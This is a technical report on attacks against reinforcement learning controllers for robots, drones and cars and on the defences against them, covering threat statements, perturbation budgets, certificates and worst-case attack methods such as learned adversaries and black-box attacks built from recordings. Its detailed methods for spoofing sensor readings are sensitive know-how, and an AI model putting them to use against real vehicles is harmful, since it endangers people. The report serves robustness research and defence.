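# Defending closed-loop reinforcement learning controllers against adversaries: why heuristic defences fall short and what the alternatives offer

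## The feedback loop and where an attacker enters it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers use it to build controllers for robots, drones, vehicles and energy storage. Such a controller runs in a closed loop. It reads sensors, acts on a physical or simulated system, and reads the sensors again, so its actions change its next measurements. The loop lets the controller correct its errors, but it also means that someone who can distort the readings a little at every step may be able to steer the whole system.

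For a controller that has to keep a two-wheeled robot upright, the robot is the plant, the control engineering term for the system being controlled. Its state is the information that determines what can happen next, such as the robot's angle of lean and wheel speed. The observation is the sensors' measurement of that state, usually with some error. The policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action, here a command to the motors. Each action is followed by a reward, a number that scores the step, such as 1 while the robot stands and 0 once it has fallen. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Many algorithms discount later rewards, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ slightly below 1.

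At the start of training, the network's weights are random and the robot falls over almost at once. The training algorithm runs many episodes, usually in a simulator, and adds some randomness to the actions so that the robot also tries actions the current policy would not choose. It then estimates which actions, in which states, led to a higher return than usual, adjusts the weights so that the policy picks those actions more often, and repeats the process. Some algorithms learn an estimate of the return that follows each action (a Q-function) and choose the action with the highest estimate, while others adjust the policy directly. Many of these methods need no equations for the plant, which is much of their appeal. But training shapes the policy only around the situations that came up, and it provides no description of what the network does in other situations.

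### Points of entry

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each time step into four exchanges: the plant enters a state, the controller receives an observation, the plant receives an action, and the controller receives a reward. An attacker may corrupt one or more of them.

False satellite signals that shift a drone's GPS position attack its observations. *ASGARD* (2026), a paper on protecting drones, also describes software exploits that overwrite program data such as the action commands, so that the policy chooses the correct action but the motors carry out a different one. A shove, an added weight or a patch of ice changes the plant's state or its dynamics, the rule by which one state leads to the next, and the controller may then fail even if its observations are accurate. Another agent in the same environment, such as a driver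 who cuts in, has a similar effect through legitimate moves. Corrupted rewards matter least once training is over, because a finished policy no longer uses them.

When the attack happens matters as much as where. In their survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) separate attacks in the training phase, which poison the data or the reward signal, from attacks in the inference phase, when the model is in use. Poisoning needs its own defences, which mostly concern where the training data came from. This report covers controllers that are already trained and in use, with fixed weights. It focuses mainly on observation attacks, which Wu and colleagues count among the most extensively studied attacks on reinforcement learning.

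### The state-adversarial decision process

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) added an attacker to this model in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process.

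1. The plant is in its true state s.
2. The attacker picks a false state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), which typically holds the near neighbours of s.
3. The policy chooses an action a on the basis of ν(s).
4. The plant moves to its next state according to p(s′ | s, a), starting from the true s.

For the balancing robot, B(s) might contain every lean angle within half a degree of the true one. Without a limit like this the problem is trivial, because an attacker who can show the controller any reading can deny it all information about the plant. The next section covers how to choose this limit, called the perturbation budget.

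Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has no memory and always answers the same state with the same false one. Against a fixed policy without memory this gives little away. As Russo and Proutiere (2019) showed in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, the attacker then faces an ordinary decision process, in which the "action" is the false state to display, and ordinary decision processes have best strategies that need no memory. (It also follows that an attacker can learn the attack by reinforcement learning.)

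In an ordinary decision process, some single policy is best from every starting state, and it need not randomise. Zhang and colleagues prove that both properties can fail for a defender under attack. In their three-state counterexample, the attacker shows the second state when the plant is in the first, and the first when it is in either of the others. The policy that is optimal without an attacker then earns no reward, while one that ignores its input and acts at random still earns some. In some problems, a defender can do better from one state only by doing worse from another, so no policy is best from every state.

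Engineers already model controllers that see the state imperfectly as partially observable Markov decision processes, in which each state has fixed probabilities of producing each observation. This model fits one particular attack, and Russo and Proutiere use it this way to argue that a policy with memory should resist better. Because the probabilities are fixed, the model does not cover an attacker who examines the finished policy and then picks the worst permitted reading.

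### Why a loop differs from a classifier

Much of the early work borrowed its attacks and defences from image classification, where fooling the classifier on one image does not change the next. In a control loop, a false reading can make the controller take a wrong action, which changes the state of the plant. The next false reading then acts on a plant that has already been disturbed.

Let x be the robot's lean, u the motor command and d the attacker's false addition to the reading, never larger than ε in either direction:

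x′ = ax + bu, with u = −k(x + d) and |d| ≤ ε.

The number a says how the lean develops if the motors do nothing, b how strongly they act, and k how hard the controller reacts to the lean it sees. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x′ = (a − bk)x − bk·d.

Write c for a − bk. With no attacker the lean shrinks by the factor c at each step, as long as |c| is below 1. With an attacker, and starting upright, the lean after many steps is

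x = −bk(d₁ + c·d₂ + c²·d₃ + …),

where d₁ is the latest false reading, d₂ the one before it, and so on. Every past falsehood is still present, only faded. The sum is largest when all its terms have the same sign and each d has its full size ε. The series 1 + |c| + |c|² + … adds up to 1/(1 − |c|), so the worst sustained displacement is

|bk|ε / (1 − |a − bk|).

With a = 1.1, b = 1 and k = 0.2, the lean grows by a tenth at each step without control and shrinks by a tenth with it. The worst displacement is 0.2ε/0.1, or 2ε. The attacker can cause it simply by reporting the lean as ε smaller than it is at every step. The first false reading moves the robot by only 0.2ε, but the displacement exceeds ε after seven steps and settles at 2ε. There the controller receives a reading of ε and applies just enough correction to hold the robot in the wrong place.

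Random sensor error of the same size moves the lean far less, because independent errors mostly cancel instead of adding up as the attacker's do. If d is uniform between −ε and ε and independent from step to step, its variance is ε²/3, and the variance of the lean settles at (bk)²(ε²/3)/(1 − c²), or about 0.07ε². The standard deviation is then about 0.265ε, less than a seventh of the attacker's displacement.

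*On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems* (Balakrishnan and Boyd, 1992) extends the balancing robot's rule to any stable linear plant with one input and one output. The rule adds up the absolute values over time of the plant's response to a single unit impulse. The total is the largest peak that an input of size 1 can cause. A Stanford lecture note, *The ℓ∞ induced norm* (2008), constructs the worst input by reversing that response in time and keeping only its signs. The worst input is therefore a steady push if the response never changes sign, and otherwise switches direction each time the reversed response does.

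Both cases turn up in the balancing robot when the designer changes only the gain k.

| Gain k | Factor c | Worst attack | Worst displacement | Standard deviation under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | same direction every step | 2ε | 0.265ε |
| 1.1 | 0 | any, since only the last reading counts | 1.1ε | 0.635ε |
| 2.0 | −0.9 | alternating direction | 20ε | 2.65ε |

In the first two rows, the gentle controller's lean varies less than half as much as the other's under random noise, so an engineer who tests with noise will prefer it. Under attack, it is much the worse of the two. A noise test can therefore understate the danger and also rank two designs in the wrong order. In the last row, a steady push against the overreacting controller achieves only about 1.05ε, while an alternating one achieves 20ε, so the attacker has to know something about the loop.

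The formula does not carry over to a neural policy on a real robot, which is not linear, but the effects of perturbations still accumulate. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) describe perturbations that cascade through a trajectory and compound over time. They also describe how an attack can leave the agent stuck in a bad region, which a linear model does not capture. For example, a robot that has fallen over stays down even if the attack stops.

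### Heuristic defences and certificates

A claim that a controller is protected can rest on tests or on a proof. The designer of a heuristic defence hardens the controller in some way, attacks it with a chosen set of methods and reports how well it held up. A certificate is a proof that, for every attack within stated assumptions, the return stays above some figure or the plant stays within some limit. The displacement formula is a small certificate that covers every sequence of false readings up to ε, including those nobody has thought of.

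Most defences in the literature are heuristic. According to McMahan and colleagues, nearly all proposed defences target one specific, known attack, so the attacker can design another. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, report that empirical defences were followed by adaptive attacks designed with those defences in mind. Li and colleagues look to certificates to break the cycle. Some designers acknowledge the limits of their own methods. *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) trains a controller against a second network that creates adverse conditions, and describes the trained controller as able to deal with adverse scenarios but "without any worst-case guarantee".

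A controller hardened against random perturbations can still be unsafe under a designed attack. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) tested hardened controllers for simulated cars and drones and measured safety cost, which adds up violations of a safety limit. On one driving task, random perturbations produced a cost of 48 for the ordinary controller and between 0.1 and 15 for versions that had trained under perturbation. Under a designed attack, the same kind of hardened controller had costs of 65 to 72.

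The balancing robot showed the same pattern, though with only one trained copy of each controller per task, the exact figures should not carry much weight. Not every heuristic failed. On another driving task, cars trained with a different safety-constrained method drove more slowly and incurred no cost at a budget of 0.10. At 0.20 their cost rose to between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary controller. A designer who tested only up to 0.10 would have seen no cost and could not have predicted the result at 0.20 from that.

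Certificates are much better than weaker defences, but people settle for less partly because strong defences are hard to compute. McMahan and colleagues show that the best attack on a fixed policy can be computed efficiently, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Once the attacker can alter observations, however, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard in general, which means that no one knows an efficient method that works in every case. Li and colleagues add that certification began with classifiers, and that a sequence of decisions is substantially harder to certify than a single prediction.

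The full criticism of existing defences is that, besides lacking proof, they rely on guesses about the attacker, need knowledge of the plant that a defender may not have, require long training, and still do not assure safety. To test whether this applies to a given defence, one can ask what its designer had to guess about the attacker and know about the plant, how much training the defence required, and what it guarantees.

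Certificates are open to the same questions. The bound of 2ε for the balancing robot assumed nothing about the attacker's method, but it did require a budget and values for a and b. Suppose the engineer measured a as 1.1 and the true value is 1.15, an error of less than five per cent. Then c is 0.95 and the worst displacement is 4ε, twice the proven bound. At a = 1.2 the formula gives no bound, and a steady push of any size makes the lean grow without limit.

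## Stating what the attacker can do and what counts as safe

The bound of 2ε on the balancing robot's lean is useful only if the engineer knows ε. Before choosing a defence, the engineer has to settle ε as part of a threat statement that covers which signals the attacker can reach, how far and for how long the attacker can falsify them, what the attacker knows about the controller, and which outcome counts as failure. Most of these details depend on facts about the plant that were not needed to train the controller.

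### Channel, duration and knowledge

Which signals an attacker can alter depends on the wiring. If the robot's tilt sensor sits on the same circuit board as the controller and the wheel speeds arrive by radio, an attacker with a transmitter can reach only the wheel speeds. Assuming that the attacker can alter every reading would overstate this attacker's power, and considering only readings would leave out a person who pushes the robot.

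Readings may also depend on one another. Suppose software calculates the rate of lean from successive angle readings, 100 times a second. An attacker can add errors to the angle that alternate between half a degree up and half a degree down. The angle then shifts by an extra degree each hundredth of a second, which adds a false rate of 100 degrees per second. A threat statement that allowed only small, separate errors in the angle and the rate would not cover this attack, even though it requires access to only one sensor.

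How long an attack must last to do harm depends on how quickly the plant responds. With the gentle gain of 0.2, a steady false reading displaces the robot by 2ε(1 − 0.9ⁿ) after n steps, which reaches nine-tenths of the maximum after 22 steps. At 100 readings a second, about a fifth of a second of jamming therefore does nearly as much harm as permanent jamming. A per-step budget, which limits the size of each false reading but not their number, suits such a plant. A building's heating responds over hours, so a fifth of a second of jamming would hardly matter, and a limit on the total over an episode may describe the attacker better. Some proofs require a limit of that form, and a later section covers the conversion.

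*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) notes that the usual attacks assume an attacker who has access to the policy's perception system and details of its training, and who can run demanding computations to alter observations in real time. An engineer who assumes a weaker attacker needs a reason, such as weights that never leave the device. If the engineer assumes full knowledge and the attacker has less, the controller is only more cautious than it had to be.

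### Norms and units

A norm measures the size of the attacker's change to an observation as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one reading, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The same budget can therefore allow very different attacks depending on the norm. The simulated humanoid that Zhang and colleagues attacked has 376 readings. Their ℓ∞ budget of 0.075 lets the attacker change every reading by 0.075 at once, which is a change of about 1.45 in the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ2 budget of 0.075, spread evenly, would allow a change of less than 0.004 to each reading.

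The ℓ∞ norm suits small errors on many sensors. An attacker who hijacks a GPS receiver may instead make one reading very wrong while the rest stay correct, so a limit on the number of false readings describes that attacker better.

Any norm that combines readings also has to combine different units, such as degrees and metres per second. Zhang and colleagues apply their budget to normalised readings, as is common. Normalising usually means subtracting a reading's average in training and dividing by its standard deviation in training, so a budget of 0.05 is a twentieth of a standard deviation. If the robot's lean had a standard deviation of 2 degrees in training, the attacker can falsify it by up to 0.1 degrees, but if a steadier controller kept the standard deviation to 1 degree, the limit is 0.05 degrees. Two controllers tested at a budget of 0.05 may therefore have faced attacks of different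 physical size, with the steadier controller facing the smaller one.

To avoid this, the engineer can set the attacker's budget in physical units for each sensor. The lower end of the range is the sensor's normal error, since nobody could tell a smaller false change from noise. The upper end is the error at which a comparison with another sensor would raise an alarm, provided the attacker cannot falsify both.

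### Where the benchmark budgets come from

Published budgets rarely come from such an exercise. Zhang and colleagues say a budget can represent bounded sensor error, for example, but their controllers run in simulators, which have no physical sensors to measure. In their tests on standard robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, the budget varies thirtyfold, from 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d to 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper and the humanoid, 0.2 for the four-legged Ant, 0.3 for an inverted pendulum and 1.5 for a reaching arm. For Atari video games it is 1/255, the smallest possible change in an eight-bit pixel, which is a property of the image format.

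In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) set the attacker's budget at 0.05 for simulated cars and 0.025 for drones and ants. They say they chose the larger budget for the cars because those tasks are "simpler and easier to train". They therefore based the budget on what the defender could learn, although in practice it would depend on the attacker's equipment.

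Such conventions are worth keeping because they let researchers compare defences on equal terms. But a defence that holds at 0.05 on Walker2d has not been matched against any real attacker, and an engineer cannot apply that figure to a drone with a spoofed GPS signal.

### Budgets that are too large or too small

Suppose the balancing robot falls once its lean passes 11 degrees. It starts with a lean of ε to the left or to the right, and the attacker reports it as upright in both cases, so the controller cannot tell them apart. Without correction the lean grows by a tenth at each step, so whatever command the controller gives, the lean reaches at least 1.1ε in one of the two cases. If ε is above 10 degrees, no controller can guarantee that the robot stays up.

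The three designs from the previous section had worst displacements of 1.1ε, 2ε and 20ε, so they survive budgets of up to 10, 5.5 and 0.55 degrees. All three would pass a test at half a degree and fail one at 12 degrees, so neither test helps the engineer choose between them.

An excessive budget does further damage if the controller trains against it. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this with a small game in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*. An agent on a platform surrounded by lava looks for a goal it cannot see. It loses 1 point for each step and 15 for touching lava, which ends the episode. The adversary chooses where the goal is and may put it in the lava. The agent trained for the worst case learned to jump into the lava at once, because searching would only have added to its losses.

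Lanier and colleagues call a condition feasible if some policy could achieve a return of at least λ under it. Their method gives the adversary a large penalty for choosing an infeasible condition, and the agent goes back to searching the platform. On three MuJoCo robots pushed by horizontal forces, ordinary worst-case training failed because the adversary kept choosing forces that no policy could withstand, while training with the penalty succeeded. The method has to train an extra policy for each condition the adversary tries, to estimate the achievable return. The designer also has to choose λ, which requires a guess about how hard deployment will be instead of a guess about the attacker.

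Their adversary changes forces and layouts, not observations, but false sensor readings can also make a task impossible, as in the balancing robot example. A real attacker is not penalised for making the task impossible. If the task is impossible under the engineer's honest estimate of the attacker's budget, better training will not help. The remedy is to cut off the attacker's access, add a sensor the attacker cannot reach, or arrange for the machine to stop safely.

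Even within one task, a single budget may be too large in some places and too small in others. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground an agent can lose nearly all its information and still recover, but on the bridge the same attack makes crossing virtually impossible. They therefore vary the strength of the attack during training so that a fraction α of what is at stake always remains achievable:

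best return under attack ≥ worst-case return + α × (normal return − worst-case return).

If the best achievable return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, setting α = 0.6 means the controller can still achieve at least 68. The rule applies to every state and action, so the attack is weaker on the bridge and stronger on open ground. Nobody knows the best achievable returns for a neural controller, so Schott and colleagues estimate them from a slightly older copy of the policy being trained.

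The experiments used one simulated robot, HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting. Controllers trained at a constant attack strength coped with that strength but not with much weaker or stronger attacks. Drawing the strength at random helped, and the adaptive rule with α = 0.6 did better still, both with and without an attack. These results are promising for training, though they come from a single robot. They do not justify equally lenient testing, because a real attacker can wait for a vulnerable moment, such as a bridge crossing.

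### Why return is the wrong measure of safety

Most of this work scores a controller by its return, which mixes progress with safety, so a controller may score higher by driving dangerously. Liu and colleagues separate the two. Their controllers maximise return subject to a limit on safety cost, and their attackers try to push the cost above that limit.

A tempting policy earns a higher return than the best policy within the safety limit. It must break the limit, since no policy within the limit can earn more than the best one. An attacker who makes an optimal safe controller earn more than usual has therefore also made it unsafe. This suggests an odd attack, which picks the false readings that raise the return the most.

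In the Car-Run task, a simulated car earns reward for speed along a track. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside the track's boundaries and another 1 for each step above a speed limit. The table gives averages over five trained controllers with 50 episodes each.

| Attack on the ordinary Car-Run controller (budget 0.05) | Return | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 561 | 0.16 |
| Random false readings | 553 | 16.7 |
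| Lowering the return | 497 | 0 |
| Raising the cost | 625 | 184 |
| Raising the return | 625 | 184 |

An engineer who looked only at return would pick the third row as the most harmful attack, although it left the car perfectly safe. The last two attacks would look like improvements, so an operator watching for a drop in performance would notice nothing wrong. But the cost is at most 2 per step, so the car was breaking at least one limit in 92 or more of the 200 steps in an episode.

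The reward-raising attack increased safety cost in all six tasks, but the higher return meant to disguise it appeared in only four. In the other two, return fell sharply, from 707 to 122 for a drone flying in a circle. The theorem covers only optimal controllers and attackers, and the trained ones are not optimal.

Liu and colleagues also trained controllers under attack, which took between four hours and seven days per controller. They prove that a controller that stays within its cost limit under the most costly attack the budget allows is safe under every attack within that budget. In practice, they approximate the most costly attack using learned estimates of future cost. Controllers trained against this approximation stayed below the limit of 5 in all six tasks when tested against it, but exceeded the limit in five tasks under the reward-raising attack, with costs of 5.3 to 13.5. The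 approximation was therefore not the most costly attack, so the proof does not cover these controllers. They were still far safer than the ordinary controllers in most tasks.

A controller can meet a limit on average safety cost and still have some very unsafe episodes. An average of 5, for example, allows one episode in ten to have a cost of 50 if the other nine have a cost of zero. If a single fall or collision is unacceptable, the threat statement has to name the states that the plant must never enter.

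### Changes of input that the norm leaves out

A budget in one norm also leaves out changes that a person would consider slight. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, so an almost invisible change can be very large in the ℓ∞ norm. Korkmaz tested Atari-playing policies on images with small shifts, rotations, blurring, compression artefacts, and changes of brightness or perspective. Making these changes requires no knowledge of the policy. In Bank Heist, a rotation of 1.4 degrees or a shift of one pixel in each direction reduced an ordinary policy's score by over 98 per cent, measured against the lowest possible score.

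Policies trained to withstand small ℓ∞ perturbations sometimes did worse than ordinary ones. For example, brightness shifts between 3.1 and 20 made one such policy collapse but barely affected the ordinary one. Korkmaz's explanation is that worst-case perturbations mostly add fine detail to an image, so training against them does little to prepare a policy for broad changes such as brightness.

This does not refute the hardening method's claims, because even a shift of 3.1 lies outside the budget of 1/255 that Zhang and colleagues used, if pixels run from 0 to 255 as Korkmaz's settings suggest. Hardening also did not always hurt. At the settings Korkmaz had used to break ordinary policies, most changes broke the hardened ones about equally, but blurring lowered one hardened Bank Heist policy's score by only 0.3 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the ordinary policy.

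A defence tied to one norm can therefore make a controller more or less robust to perturbations outside that norm, and only testing can show which. Korkmaz tested only image inputs, so it is unclear how far this applies to controllers that read a few sensors. Sensors have their own natural errors, such as a constant offset, a wrong scale or a delay. If a speed sensor reads 2 per cent high, the error grows with speed, and no fixed ε describes it well. A threat statement should list such errors separately and require a test of each.

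### A threat statement for a simulated car

The published details of Car-Run are enough to state fully what the attacker can do and what counts as safe. The right-hand column lists what an engineer would need to find out to do the same for a real car.

| Decision | Car-Run, as Liu and colleagues tested it | For a real car |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | All the controller's readings, but not its commands or the car itself | Which readings pass over a radio link or shared network |
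| Norm and budget | ℓ∞, up to 0.05 on each reading | A limit for each sensor in metres or metres per second, based on its normal error and on what a second sensor would catch |
| Duration | Every step of a 200-step episode | How soon someone would notice, and how quickly the car can drift off the track |
| Knowledge | The policy's weights, with estimates of future reward and cost | Who can obtain the software, and whether they can compute a false reading in time (Liu and colleagues needed up to 10 milliseconds) |
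| Failure | An average cost above 5 per episode | Positions and speeds that the car must never reach |
| Other input errors | None | Offset, scale error and delay, each with its own range |

The ordinary controller fails this standard. A controller trained against the reward-raising attack had an average cost of 0.04 under that attack and 0.02 under the cost-raising one, but its return was about 11 per cent lower when nobody was attacking. The trained controller meets the standard only if no stronger attack exists within the same limits.

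## Measuring the worst case with attacks

A defender can check whether a stronger attack exists within the limits of the threat statement by trying to build one. The defender feeds the controller false readings within the budget and records the return, the safety cost and any failures. The result depends heavily on how the defender chooses the readings.

### From random noise to value estimates

The weakest test adds random noise. At each step the tester changes every reading by a random amount between −ε and ε or, in a harsher version, by exactly −ε or ε with equal probability. Neither version requires any knowledge of the controller. With the gentle gain of 0.2, even the harsher version gives the balancing robot's lean a standard deviation of only about 0.46ε, compared with a worst-case displacement of 2ε.

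Gradient attacks calculate how to change the readings instead of changing them at random. An attacker with the policy's weights can compute, for each reading, whether raising it slightly makes a given action more or less likely. The one-step version moves every reading by the full ε in the direction that makes the policy's preferred action less likely. The calculation is accurate only close to the true reading, so later versions take many small steps and recalculate after each one. With both versions, the action that the policy picks instead may be almost as good.

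Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed an attack that searches for the false reading that changes the action the most. It requires the weights but no estimate of how good an action is, and a large change is not always harmful. The balancing robot's motor command changes by kε whether the reported lean is too high or too low, so the attack does not favour either direction. If the direction varies at random, the attack is no better than the coin toss, but if the direction stays the same, the robot ends up at 2ε.

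An attack guided by a value function can distinguish the two directions. It estimates the return that follows each action and searches for the false reading that leads the policy to the action with the lowest estimate. The attacker needs the weights and a value function. Training often produces a value function, but Zhang and colleagues found it a poor or impractical guide in many cases, so they trained a separate, more stable one for the attack.

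Even a perfect value estimate can misguide an attack if it describes the policy without an attacker, because it is calculated as if all readings from the next step on will be accurate. For this reason, Russo and Proutiere call such attacks a first-order approximation of the best one. On the balancing robot, the approximation loses nothing, since more lean now always allows more lean later. A delivery robot at a junction could be different. Suppose one false reading sends it on a detour that loses 10 points, and another sends it along a ledge, which loses only 2. The estimate ranks the detour as worse, so the value-guided attack chooses it. On the ledge, however, a second false reading would make the robot fall and lose another 100 points, so the best attack removes 102 points in total instead of 10.

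### The best attack as an ordinary decision problem

An attacker can plan ahead like this because attacking a fixed policy is an ordinary decision process, as Russo and Proutiere showed. The policy is part of the plant, the attacker's action is a false state ŝ from the permitted set B(s), and the attacker's reward is the negative of the controller's reward.

Let V(s) be the return that the controller can still expect from state s under the best attack. It satisfies

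V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where π(a | ŝ) is the probability that the policy chooses a when it receives ŝ, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the plant then moves to s′, and R is the reward for the step. Zhang and colleagues prove that one can solve this equation by repetition. Start with any guess for V, put it into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1 per cent of its original size after 44 rounds. A defender with an accurate model of a small system can therefore calculate the worst case without testing anything.

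Zhang, Chen and colleagues demonstrate this on a grid of squares in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). An agent earns 1 point for reaching a target, which ends the game, and loses 1 point whenever it enters a trap. Its policy is a table with an action for each square, and without an attacker it walks to the target. The attacker may report one of the four neighbouring squares instead of the true one. Under the best attack, the agent repeatedly enters a trap, and its losses grow without limit.

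The failure comes from the policy, which is right for every square but makes no allowance for the agent being wrong about which square it is on. It cannot come from a network that overreacts to small changes, because no neural network is involved. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat these two weaknesses as separate problems. Testers should too, since an attack that targets only a network's oversensitivity may miss a flaw in the policy itself.

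### Learned adversaries

A robot with dozens of continuous readings has too many states for a table, so in 2021 Zhang and colleagues trained a second neural network to attack the controller. This adversary receives the true state and outputs a change to the readings, which the software clips to the budget. The adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the adversary to maximize it. The tester does not need the controller's weights but must be able to run the controller, with its plant or a simulator, throughout training.

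The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for controllers without any defence. All of them ran in the MuJoCo simulator.

| Robot (budget) | No attack | Random noise | Largest action change | Value estimate from training | Separate value estimate | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3167 | 2101 | 1410 | 1464 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4472 | 3007 | 2869 | 3424 | 1336 | 1086 |
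| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 7117 | 5486 | 1836 | 5761 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5687 | 5261 | 1759 | 4934 | 268 | −872 |

These figures are dated, but they show how much the choice of test matters. Random noise reduced the Ant's return by about 7 per cent, so an engineer who tested only with noise would have been satisfied. The strongest earlier attack nearly stopped the Ant, and the learned adversary made it walk backwards. More information did not always help the attacker. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, attacks using the value estimate left over from training were weaker than random noise.

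The results also took a good deal of work. For each controller, Zhang and colleagues trained between 100 and 200 adversaries with different settings and reported the most damaging one. A tester who trains a single adversary with the default settings may get a much milder result. (Picking the lowest of 200 averages also picks up some luck, so it is worth running the winner again on fresh episodes.)

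### Searching over actions instead of readings

A learned adversary has to choose a value for every reading at every step, which means 111 numbers for the Ant and a whole image for a video game. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) points out that a false reading matters only through the action it causes, and that there are usually far fewer possible actions than possible readings, with at most 18 actions in an Atari game.

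PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director) splits the attack into two parts. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, receives the true state and outputs a direction in which to push the controller's choice of action. The actor, which involves no learning, uses the controller's weights to search for the false reading, within the budget, that pushes the choice furthest in that direction. The director then receives the controller's reward with the sign reversed, so over many episodes it learns which pushes do the most damage in the long run.

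In principle, searching this way does not weaken the attack. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one of the most damaging changes to the policy lies at the outer edge of what the budget allows, so the attacker only needs to try each direction and push as far as possible. The guarantee holds if the actor solves its search exactly and the director learns the best strategy, but in practice both only come close.

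The saving was largest on images. Without an attack, an ordinary controller for the game Pong scored 21, the maximum. It still scored 20 against an adversary that had learned to change the pixels directly. PA-AD, trained for the same number of steps, brought the score down to −21, the minimum. A much simpler attack, which only made the best action less likely, brought it down to −10. The direct adversary is the strongest method in theory, but a tester who relied on it alone would have declared this controller robust.

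The budget in that test was 0.0002 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. This is about a twentieth of the smallest change an eight-bit image can record, so an attacker could make a change that small only inside the software, after the pixel values are converted to decimals. The result is good evidence that the network is extremely sensitive, but weaker evidence that anyone could exploit this through a camera.

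On the simulated robots, PA-AD reduced the return to 160 for Hopper, 804 for Walker2d and −2580 for the Ant, well below the returns under the learned adversary. On HalfCheetah the learned adversary was stronger, reducing the return to −660 compared with −356 for PA-AD. Both methods would find the best attack if their training worked perfectly. Since their results differ, at least one of them missed it on each robot, and possibly both did.

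PA-AD needs the controller's weights, which a defender has anyway. An attacker may not have them.

### Attacks built from recordings

The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* has 20 recorded episodes of safe operation, a simulator of the same task, and the ability to read and alter the controller's observations during the attack. It does not have the controller's weights or any value estimates, and it cannot try out inputs on the controller beforehand.

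The attacker uses a simulator and recordings of safe behaviour to build three models. The first is a substitute controller, which learns the task in the simulator. The second gives each situation a danger score by learning to distinguish the situations the substitute gets into from those in the recordings. Since the recordings contain only safe behaviour, a high score suggests that a situation is unsafe. The third model predicts the next observation. The attack then searches for false readings that would lead the substitute into situations with high danger scores, and feeds them to the real controller in the hope that it reacts in the same way.

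The attack often made the controller less safe. On one map in the driving simulator MetaDrive, it raised the safety cost from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode, while the return fell only slightly, from 256.5 to 246.7. The cost is the number of steps above 10 km/h, so the car was speeding for only about 12 steps in an episode of up to 1,001. The damage was far more serious in a task where a drone has to stay inside a corridor and below a speed limit. The cost there rose from 0 to 256, so the drone was breaking a limit in most of the 300 steps.

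The study covered five tasks at three budgets each. The attack did more damage than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations and less in the other three. One of those three was the drone task at a budget of 0.10, where the attack produced a cost of 66 over 50 episodes and random noise produced 129 in a smaller test of 20 episodes. Random noise is so easy to run that there is no reason to leave it out of an evaluation.

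An attacker can also use recordings of a different controller. Across 11 pairings of separately trained controllers, attacks using recordings of one controller worked about as well against the other as attacks using the target's own recordings. An engineer who assumes a weak attacker because the weights never leave the device should therefore also check whether anyone has published recordings of a safe controller for the same task.

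The next trial used a physical robot, a small wheeled vehicle that drove around an indoor track in segments of 300 steps. Its controller received 130 numbers, of which 128 were a compressed version of the camera image and two were the forward speed and the rate of turn. The attack changed each number by up to 0.1, as someone who had broken into the robot's software might do. The trial did not test attacks on the camera itself.

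| What changed the readings | Knowledge of the controller | Segments that ended off the track |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 of 20 |
| Random noise | None | 0 of 5 |
| Largest action change, calculated on the substitute | None | 10 of 25 |
| Danger score, calculated on the substitute | None | 17 of 19 |
| Danger score, calculated on the real controller | Weights | 5 of 5 |
| The controller's own estimate of future cost | That estimate | 3 of 10 |

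Five clean runs are weak evidence, since they would still happen about once in eight attempts if noise threw the robot off the track a third of the time. But the robot also stayed on the track in nine further runs with noise twice as large, which makes the evidence for the contrast much stronger. Surprisingly, the attacker in the last row had inside information but did worse than one without it. The cost estimate hardly varied within the budget, and following it mostly made the robot slow down.

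### Attacks through another agent's behaviour

Sometimes an attacker cannot alter the sensor readings directly but can still choose what the sensors pick up, as when a driver moves into view of another car's camera. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested this idea on pairs of competing simulated robots. The attacker controls the victim's opponent. Because the victim's weights stay fixed, the attacker again faces an ordinary decision problem, with the opponent's movements as the actions.

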